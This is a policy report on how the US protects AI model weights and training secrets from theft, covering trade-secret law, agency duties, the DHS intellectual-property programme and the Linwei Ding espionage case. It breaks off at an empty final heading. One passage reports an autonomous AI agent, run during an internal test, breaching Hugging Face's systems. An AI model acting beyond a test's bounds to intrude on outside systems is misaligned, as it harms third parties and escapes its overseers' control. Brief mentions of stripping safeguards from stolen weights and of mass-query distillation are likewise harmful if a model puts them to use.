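# How Governments Protect AI Model Weights and Trade Secrets from Theft

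## AI secrets, how they are taken, and who protects them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold information that costs a great deal to produce and very little to copy: the trained models, the unpublished methods behind them, and the abilities that show in the models' answers. Rival firms, criminals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want it. Governments now treat protecting it as partly their responsibility, especially in the United States, where most developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) are based. No single American law or agency covers the field. Officials instead use trade-secret law, export controls, sanctions, security advice and voluntary cooperation, most of which predate the technology.

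### What an AI company can lose

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called *model weights*. Training adjusts the weights, and a computer then uses them to turn each user's input into an answer. The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially.

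A stolen copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and the thief avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. To run the stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an engineer might infer from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in a server's memory, says a competitor can offer the stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost. The thief also gains control over how the model behaves. Many safeguards against misuse are in the weights, and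 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and pass the model on.

The stolen copy is still worth a little less than the original because it doesn't improve, while the owner keeps the staff who built the model and will release a better one.

*Training secrets* are the unpublished know-how behind a model, such as code, data recipes, chip designs and experimental results. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques among these secrets. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result.

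Methods are also hard to secure. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable could be explained in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method gives no model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To use the method, the thief still needs chips, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If someone had stolen this technique before it was published, it would have improved successive generations of the thief's models.

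A rival can also imitate a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. The imitation may be good enough for the rival's purposes. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*, and it is a standard way for developers to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. When it breaks the owner's terms or access limits, it is *unauthorised distillation*, which the US government calls "adversarial distillation".

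### The three routes of loss

Outsiders can break into AI companies' systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and datasets, disclosed a breach that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from end to end. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents behind it ran on two of its models and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue had already suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. No foreign state was involved, but the episode suggests that a sophisticated intrusion may not need a team of skilled people. Intruders also have many places to attack a model in commercial use, because its owner may run copies on rented chips and in shared data centres.

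An *insider*, meaning an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access, does not need to break in. In the best-known case, a jury convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Many insiders who give secrets away intend no harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, from amateurs to the most capable states. Their main worries included staff talking too freely at conferences or parties, which a firewall cannot prevent.

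Mass querying requires only the access a customer has. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That averages around 700 exchanges per account, few enough that any one account could look like it belonged to a busy but ordinary user.

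A single incident can involve more than one route. In 2026 a small group gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected companies were then testing. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group guessed the model's online location. It had help from information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and from access that one member had through contract work. The group used the model, but nothing in that account suggests that it took the weights.

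### What makes information a trade secret

Much of the legal protection for these assets runs through trade-secret law. Under US federal law, information is a *trade secret* if it meets three conditions:

- It is secret: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- It has economic value because it is secret.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

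The weights of a closed model on a well-guarded server should meet all three requirements, while published weights meet none. A model's answers are harder to classify because the company provides them to customers in the ordinary course of business.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention. In return, the inventor may stop others from using it, usually for 20 years from filing, even if they arrived at it on their own. A trade secret has no expiry date, but it generally ends once the information is public. Its owner also has no claim against a rival who makes the same discovery independently or works it out by taking apart a lawfully obtained product. For AI methods, secrecy is often the easy choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, and a patent takes far longer to obtain.

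Copyright arises automatically and covers original expression, such as the text of a program, but not the underlying idea or method. A competitor who learns a training technique from stolen code and writes a new program around it therefore might not infringe copyright. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because US law requires a human author and an automated process sets the numbers.

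### Why governments step in

One reason officials give for protecting AI models is economic advantage. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models and of exploiting American expertise (PBS, 2026). A country whose firms can copy a model saves the cost of developing it and can catch up sooner.

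The other reason is national security, since people could use a stolen model to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a legitimate developer.

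Companies have strong motives to guard their AI secrets, but they may still protect them too little without government help. A company can be expected to spend on security in proportion to its own likely loss, while much of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. AI developers also lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence and may be unable to afford adequate protection alone, as Bengio and colleagues note. These arguments for public action are strongest for attacks by foreign states and weakest for ordinary commercial copying, where the owner bears most of the loss and can go to court.

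The US government also encourages developers to release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House left the decision to each developer but promised a supportive environment for open models. It argued that start-ups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data need them, and that American open models could become global standards. It also told federal departments to help companies protect their AI innovations from hackers and insiders.

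The two policies are consistent on economic grounds, because an owner chooses to publish a model but does not consent to its theft. They are less consistent on security grounds, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model as easily as from a stolen one of equal ability. This tension is tolerable only while companies' closed models are clearly more capable than their published ones. Bengio and colleagues put that lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. By that measure, a thief who takes a leading closed model gains less than a year over someone who downloads the best published one, though the gain would be larger for a model its developer had not yet released.

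American policy on this point may be changing. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack on its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company.

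### Which US agency does what

Responsibility for protecting AI secrets is spread widely across the US government. In June, the president addressed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to fifteen officials, from the Treasury secretary to the director of the FBI. The commerce secretary is not among them, although the Commerce Department runs both the main export controls and the government's centre for AI standards.

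| Agency | Main task in protecting AI secrets |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) and the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center (IPR Center), which it leads | Investigate intellectual-property theft and coordinate other agencies' work on it |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warns companies of cyber threats and advises on defences |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates trade-secret theft and economic espionage |
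| Department of Justice | Prosecutes those crimes |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps willing companies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses sensitive exports and keeps the Entity List of restricted foreign parties |
| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Evaluates models and works with developers on security standards |
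| Department of the Treasury | Imposes financial sanctions on foreign parties |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Coordinates policy against unauthorised distillation |

NSPM-11 recently directed the NSA's director and the defence secretary to develop protection protocols with "willing private-sector companies", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, so companies can decline to take part. Treasury may gain a larger role under the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions against foreign parties responsible for extracting models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

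In practice the agencies' tasks overlap. The FBI's intellectual-property unit, which handles trade-secret theft, has its office inside the IPR Center. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three agencies jointly accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Some of the agencies also come to AI from work on physical goods, but a copied file of weights involves no shipment that a customs officer could inspect. IPR Center's *About the Center* lists 25 partner agencies and describes the national-security danger of intellectual-property crime as one of counterfeit products in military supply chains.

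### The public record of thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. They did find reports of other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The incidents at Hugging Face and around Mythos were serious, but the first was a test that got out of control and the second was unauthorised use of a model.

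In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. According to RAND, one of these leaks, and arguably both, irretrievably released a model that was then among the world's best. In both cases the owner had already given the file to outsiders, and the person who published it abused that trust without having to break through the owner's defences. The leaks are evidence of the risks of sharing weights, but they are little guide to how well a closed company's servers would withstand a capable attacker.

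The known cases are leaks rather than thefts partly because leaks are public and thefts can stay hidden. Someone who steals weights for private use leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet, and a foreign intelligence service would keep quiet for years. A company that discovers a theft may not have to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena argue from the Hugging Face case that the United States needs stronger rules on sharing information about such incidents. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. It is somewhat better evidence that no thief has yet published a leading closed model, because publishing the file would reveal the theft.

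## The Homeland Security programme on AI intellectual property

In 2023 the US government tried to give AI developers somewhere to report theft of their intellectual property (IP). On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 5.2(d) required the secretary of homeland security to develop a "training, analysis, and evaluation program to mitigate AI-related IP risks" within 180 days, by 27 April 2024. The secretary had to work through the director of the IPR Center and consult the attorney general.

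Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, presented combating AI-related IP theft as one of his department's main jobs under the order. In a statement quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, he listed it alongside managing AI in critical infrastructure and reducing the risk that AI helps someone make weapons of mass destruction.

### What the order asked for

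The programme had five duties:

1. Assign staff to collect and analyse reports of AI-related IP theft, to investigate incidents that bear on national security and, where the law allows, to take enforcement action.
2. Share information and coordinate this work with the FBI, Customs and Border Protection, other federal agencies, state and local agencies, and suitable international organisations.
3. Write guidance and other resources to help companies reduce the risk of AI-related IP theft.
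4. Share information and good practice with AI developers and police, so that they can identify incidents, learn what the law requires, develop countermeasures and "evaluate AI systems for IP law violations".
5. Help the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, a White House official, to bring AI into the government's Joint Strategic Plan on enforcing IP law.

The order did not define "AI-related IP theft", and the phrase can cover very different crimes. Someone might steal a model's weights from the company that trained it. A counterfeiter might use a chatbot to write convincing advertisements for fake handbags. Or an AI system might reproduce a novelist's work without permission. The paragraph's stated purpose is to assist "developers of AI", which suggests that its drafters had theft from AI companies in mind. But most of the duties would apply equally to counterfeiting, and the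 fourth clearly extends to AI systems that infringe other people's rights.

That fourth duty fits poorly with the others, because a developer that reported a theft would have been dealing with an office that also checked AI systems for infringement. Authors, artists and news organisations were already suing AI companies for training on their work, and the courts had not settled whether such training was lawful. A company's lawyers might reasonably have advised it to avoid the office.

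Section 5.2(d) also lacked several things that a working programme would need. It provided no money or new legal powers. It did not oblige companies to report thefts, so the new staff would have depended on companies reporting them voluntarily. Another part of the order separately required some developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights. The section also did not require the department to publish an account of its work, which makes the programme hard to assess from outside.

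### The office that got the job

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the department's main criminal-investigation service, leads the IPR Center, which brings together investigators and officials from many agencies. One of the centre's deputy directors comes from Customs and Border Protection and another from the FBI, according to IPR Center biographies. Companies and members of the public can send the centre tips about IP crime, and its staff can pass them to the agency best placed to act.

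Most of this work concerns counterfeit goods, pirated films and trade fraud. The fullest public account is in IPEC's *Annual Intellectual Property Report to Congress* (2025), IPEC being the office of the enforcement coordinator. It covers the fiscal year from October 2023 to September 2024, and its appendix on Homeland Security describes the centre's operations one by one:

- Operation Apothecary targets counterfeit and unapproved medicines that arrive by post, courier or land.
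- Operation Engine Newity deals with fake car parts. In September 2024 it supported searches in and around London in which police seized about 500 suspected counterfeit airbags.
- Operation Team Player goes after fake sports merchandise. Agents in Las Vegas seized about 4,600 items in the week before the Super Bowl.
- Operation In Our Sites pursues websites that sell or stream infringing material, and helped agents to seize 371 internet domains during the year.
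- Operation Chain Reaction looks for counterfeit microelectronics in military supplies.

The centre received more than 27,678 leads that year. A partner organisation, the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, indexed and researched 21,029 of them, and 124 went to HSI field offices for investigation. IPEC does not break the leads down by type, so it is unknown how many concerned trade secrets or AI.

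The centre's remit includes trade secrets, though they are a small part of this record. In January 2024 it held a webinar for 91 people on preparing cases for law enforcement, to follow up on a summit that had covered trade-secret protection. Its staff also helped teach foreign prosecutors and judges about trade-secret theft, including in India and Mongolia.

There was a reasonable case for choosing this office, which already had an intake for tips, working relations with the FBI and customs, and long experience of persuading companies to share evidence. Judging by its operations, it had much less experience with the kind of theft that worries an AI developer. An investigator can identify a fake airbag by comparing it with a real one, but to show that someone has copied a file of weights, they would need server logs, access records and staff who understand how the company trains and stores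 its models. The FBI was better placed for such cases, and it investigated Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in 2026.

### The course

The clearest product of the centre's work on AI is a training course, designed mainly for small and medium-sized businesses and offered with support from Michigan State University's Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection. According to the announcement, IPR Center's *Artificial Intelligence Training for Brand Protection Professionals*, the course provides a baseline understanding of AI, explains the threats and benefits that AI brings to IP protection, and helps participants find resources for an "AI-aware brand protection toolkit". Brand protection means keeping fakes of a company's products off the market.

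This partly meets the duty to produce guidance for companies. It is of little use to a frontier developer, which employs AI experts and whose problem is not fake products. In the announcement, Ivan Arvelo, the centre's director, spoke of supporting "brands" and did not mention AI companies.

The course may not have resulted from the order, which the announcement does not mention. The announcement is undated, but it quotes Arvelo as director, and an acting director still represented the centre at an INTERPOL meeting at the end of May 2024. The launch therefore probably came after the April deadline.

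### The Michigan State study

The research behind the course did fall within the 180 days. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Protection* (Alhabash, Kammel and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey and interviews that the IPR Center and the university conducted jointly, partly to decide what the training should contain. The survey ran from 22 March to 12 April 2024. The researchers sent it to the university centre's mailing list of about 5,000 people and organisations in IP and brand protection, and offered a free course module as an incentive. 323 people took part, and 126 of them completed it. The published response rate is 8.5%, but 323 out of 5,000 is about 6.5%, and 126 is about 2.5%.

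About 30% of the respondents were brand owners or other IP rights holders, 16% worked in law firms, 14% in law enforcement, 12% for technology or service providers and 10% in universities. The researchers did not report AI developers as a separate group. They also interviewed 13 people, including brand owners, a publisher, a literary agent and a retired state prosecutor. The interviews averaged 53 minutes.

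Respondents rated most statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted any answer from five to seven as agreement.

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an extreme threat to IP | 21% | 22% | 57% |
| The threat will increase significantly in the next few years | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| AI is beneficial to IP protection | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| My organisation is not equipped to handle AI threats | 40% | 22% | 38% |
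| My organisation has committed resources to them | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| My organisation has educated its staff about them | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| My organisation has a plan for them | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| My organisation has a protocol for them | 63% | 19% | 18% |

The 57% of respondents who called AI an extreme threat include people who agreed only slightly. More respondents thought AI beneficial to IP protection than thought it an extreme threat, so many must have thought both. While 38% said their organisation was not equipped, 40% disagreed. The figures for concrete steps are more informative, because respondents can more easily know whether their employer has a protocol than whether it is "equipped". Even so, 18% is about 23 people if the base is the 126 who finished the survey. All respondents came from one mailing list, and people already interested in AI may have been more likely to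 answer.

Alhabash and colleagues also asked about 33 ways in which criminals might use AI, such as stealing passwords, evading detection and manipulating people. On average, respondents rated the harm from each type between 5.6 and 5.8 out of seven, and the chance of defeating it between 4.2 and 4.4. For a typical activity, 19% said they weren't familiar enough with it to judge the harm, and 29% could not judge whether it could be defeated. This unfamiliarity supports the case for some kind of training, though it doesn't show that the training works.

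The results include very little about theft from AI developers. When the researchers asked which kinds of IP AI currently threatened, 40% of respondents chose copyright and only 23% trade secrets, although 32% expected a threat to trade secrets in future. The interviewees talked about counterfeit packaging that looked better than the original, fake reviews and automated advertising. One described translators who upload whole books to a chatbot to speed up their work, which exposes a publisher's material rather than an AI developer's. In their review of earlier work, the researchers briefly discussed the copying of AI models and mentioned watermarks as a possible defence.

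The study appeared in August 2025, sixteen months after the survey closed. The field had changed a good deal since the figures were collected, and the order was no longer in force.

### The missing evidence

Little public information exists about the rest of the programme. The annual report to Congress is the natural place to look, because its reporting year began on 1 October 2023 and covers all 180 days of the order.

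The 47-page Homeland Security appendix is detailed enough to list information booths at trade shows and a talk to about 23 student interns, but it contains nothing about the order, staff for AI-related theft or the AI course. Other parts of the report do deal with AI. Robertson (2025), writing for the news service MLex, noted that the report lists guidance on AI issues.

The department's other progress statements are consistent with this. *DHS Marks 270 Days Since President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Werner, 2024) summarises what the department had announced by that summer: a test of AI tools for finding software flaws, a plan for working with allies, the hiring of AI specialists and a new safety board. The summary does not include an IP programme. Later in 2024 the department reported on three trials of generative AI, including one at HSI. In FedScoop's coverage, HSI said it would keep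 testing open-source models to help investigators, but did not mention theft.

The lack of any mention is stronger evidence that the centre has not written guidance for AI developers than that HSI has no one investigating AI theft. Companies can only use guidance they can find, so some trace of it should be visible. But an agency may have good reason not to publicise a team that works on national-security cases. HSI could have assigned people to AI theft without telling the public, though these accounts contain no evidence that it did.

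It is hard to tell whether the order improved information sharing. The FBI and customs already had senior officials inside the IPR Center, and the centre already checked leads with other agencies to keep investigations from interfering with each other. A work-sharing agreement specifically on AI theft would have been new, but neither the appendix nor Werner's summary mentions one. They also don't mention any method of evaluating AI systems for violations of IP law.

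The duty to help with the national plan depended on a new plan being written. *Reports and Documents*, an archived White House list that ends in January 2025, shows strategic plans from 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2020. The last covered 2020 to 2023, and the Biden administration left office without issuing another.

### Revocation and what followed

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after the deadline for the IP programme. The revocation ended the presidential instruction to run the programme but did not affect the IPR Center, which Congress had established in the Trade Facilitation and Trade Enforcement Act of 2015. The centre could still collect reports of AI theft and teach its course.

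In an August 2025 update, Werner wrote that some of the department's work under the old order, including AI trials and hiring, continued while the new administration reviewed its scope. The collaboration with Michigan State also continued after the order ended, at least until it published the study.

The Trump administration has since given the department other work on protecting AI, most of it concerned with security. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Homeland Security is to join the Defense Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in helping leading developers protect their innovations, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also recommends that the department run a centre for sharing information about threats to AI.

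Another executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, has a stated policy that includes protecting American intellectual property from "adversarial exploitation and theft", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. But the department's known tasks under the order are narrower. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the homeland security secretary a part in defending federal computer systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that the Treasury leads the work on deploying frontier models securely, with support from Homeland Security and the Defense Department.

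This approach is better suited to some kinds of theft than the 2023 programme was. Cybersecurity specialists can help a developer keep intruders out, whereas the IPR Center would mostly have become involved after a theft. The specialists can do less when an engineer takes a training method to a rival, because the company then needs an investigator who can gather evidence for a court.

HSI still has a role there, and it has two established ways of reaching companies. Through Operation Joint Venture, the IPR Center briefs rights holders, manufacturers, importers and shippers on IP crime and collects leads from them. Through Project Shield America, an older programme, HSI agents visit firms that make or export sensitive technology, explain the export rules and ask them to report suspicious enquiries. These visits can help with advanced chips, because a foreign buyer who wants controlled equipment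 usually has to approach a seller. They help much less with weights or training secrets, which a thief can copy from a server without contacting a seller.

In the September 2026 accusation against six Chinese companies over distillation, the department took part through CISA, not through HSI or the IPR Center.

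## Trade-secret law and prosecutions

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 is the federal law that makes most thefts of an AI company's secrets a crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a civil claim, so the owner can sue in federal court whether or not prosecutors bring charges. Both laws apply only to information that qualifies as a trade secret.

### The two crimes

The Economic Espionage Act contains two main offences, both in Title 18 of the US Code. *Economic espionage* (section 1831) is stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. *Theft of trade secrets* (section 1832) is stealing one for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner. For either offence, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission, but they don't have to prove that anyone used it.

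| | Economic espionage (1831) | Theft of trade secrets (1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Required intent | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | The defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer |
| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
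| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

These maximums apply to each count. The U.S. Department of Justice gave the figures for individuals when it expanded the charges against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer.

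A theft can count as espionage under section 1831 even if no foreign government ordered it. Before his trial, Ding argued that the charge could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and held that the text requires no contact with a government, Courthouse News reported. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already considered the same argument in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the appeal of a former General Electric engineer who had sought Chinese state funding for his own businesses. It held that intending to benefit a foreign government is enough, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

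### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI) run efficiently in its data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets he took into seven categories. Three concern Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit: its internal specifications, the machines and systems that use it, and the software that manages it. Two concern Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two concern the hardware and software of a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

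None of the categories includes model weights, so the files could help a rival build an AI supercomputer but would not provide a model to run on it.

According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 copied documents totaling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of them were trade secrets, which they grouped into seven categories. They charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category, for a total of 14 counts.

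### How the copying went unnoticed

Ding's job gave him permission to read the documents. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google cloud account. Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer.

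Google had software for catching such transfers. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting stripped out details the software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the source folder. The software also had to sift through the roughly six million uploads and downloads it recorded each day. If each of Ding's documents counted as one event, they made up roughly one in 1.7 million events over the period.

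Google's systems were also supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. In December 2023, while Ding was in China raising money, his intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in California on three days, and nobody at Google noticed the mismatch at the time.

Google kept its legal protection despite these failures, because the law requires an owner to take reasonable measures but does not require that they succeed. In the indictment, prosecutors could cite guards, activity logs, restricted access and signed confidentiality agreements.

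### How Google found out

Google's monitoring caught a small part of the copying. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a Google investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding said he wasn't planning to leave and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. The investigator closed the case without discovering the 1,000 or more files from the previous year.

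Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judging by those dates, he had already signed the statement.

Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first of them. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, so without the tip he would probably have left the country with the files.

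### The verdict and the partial acquittal

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

The defence had described the files as notes Ding kept for his own career. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). An expert witness for Ding thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. But the theft charges required an intention to profit from the secrets, not a finished copy or a sale. Ding had sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document saying that they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

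On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the seven theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

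Ding's espionage convictions were overturned only partly because his links were to Chinese companies rather than to the Chinese state, which is the explanation given in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors had evidence that he wanted to work with two state-controlled organisations, and he had applied to a government talent programme, promising to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

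The bigger problem was timing. At a June hearing reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria pointed out that the theft charged in the indictment ended in April 2023, while the evidence about state organisations dated from September or October. He called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding already had that aim in the spring. The December 2023 download came after the contacts with those organisations, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as the theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

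Prosecutors might therefore have won on much the same facts if they had drafted the case differently. The ruling still matters for AI companies, because an engineer may well copy files first and look for backers later. Prosecutors can convict that engineer of theft, but they will struggle to prove economic espionage unless they can show that the engineer already had the required intent when copying the files.

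### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). In October the government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with its investor (VOA Chinese, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

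The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum for a single count. Federal sentencing guidelines base the punishment for theft largely on the financial loss the thief caused or intended. MLex reported that Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended any. Almost anyone caught copying an AI secret before using it could make the same argument, because the owner still has the original.

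Other engineers have received longer terms:

- Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking self-driving-car secrets from Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.
- Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer, got 24 months for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.
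- Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology for detecting missile launches, the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

Levandowski and Gong pleaded guilty, which normally shortens a sentence, so the gap between their terms and Ding's is wider than it looks.

### The China Initiative

In April 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria had also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Levandowski's case is weak evidence against that suspicion. He took secrets from the same company and had no connection with China, but a judge in a civil suit had publicly referred him to prosecutors.

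In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritize cases of economic espionage and other security offences connected with China. Civil-rights groups and many academics said that it led to racial profiling. They pointed to scientists of Chinese origin whom prosecutors had charged with hiding ties to Chinese institutions rather than with theft. Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

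Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao examined 77 China Initiative cases for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. A campaign against theft for China would probably produce a high share of Chinese defendants even if prosecutors were fair, so the share alone does not prove profiling. The failed cases against academics support the critics more strongly, because they suggest that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence than usual.

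The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led its National Security Division, said genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutions and his review had not found that bias drove them. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had fed a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department continued the work within a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

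Ding's prosecutors took some care over this, and one told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was not a crime. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. AI companies also have reason to care about fairness, because they employ many researchers born in China. Researchers who leave because they fear suspicion can lawfully take a lot of know-how with them.

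### The civil claim

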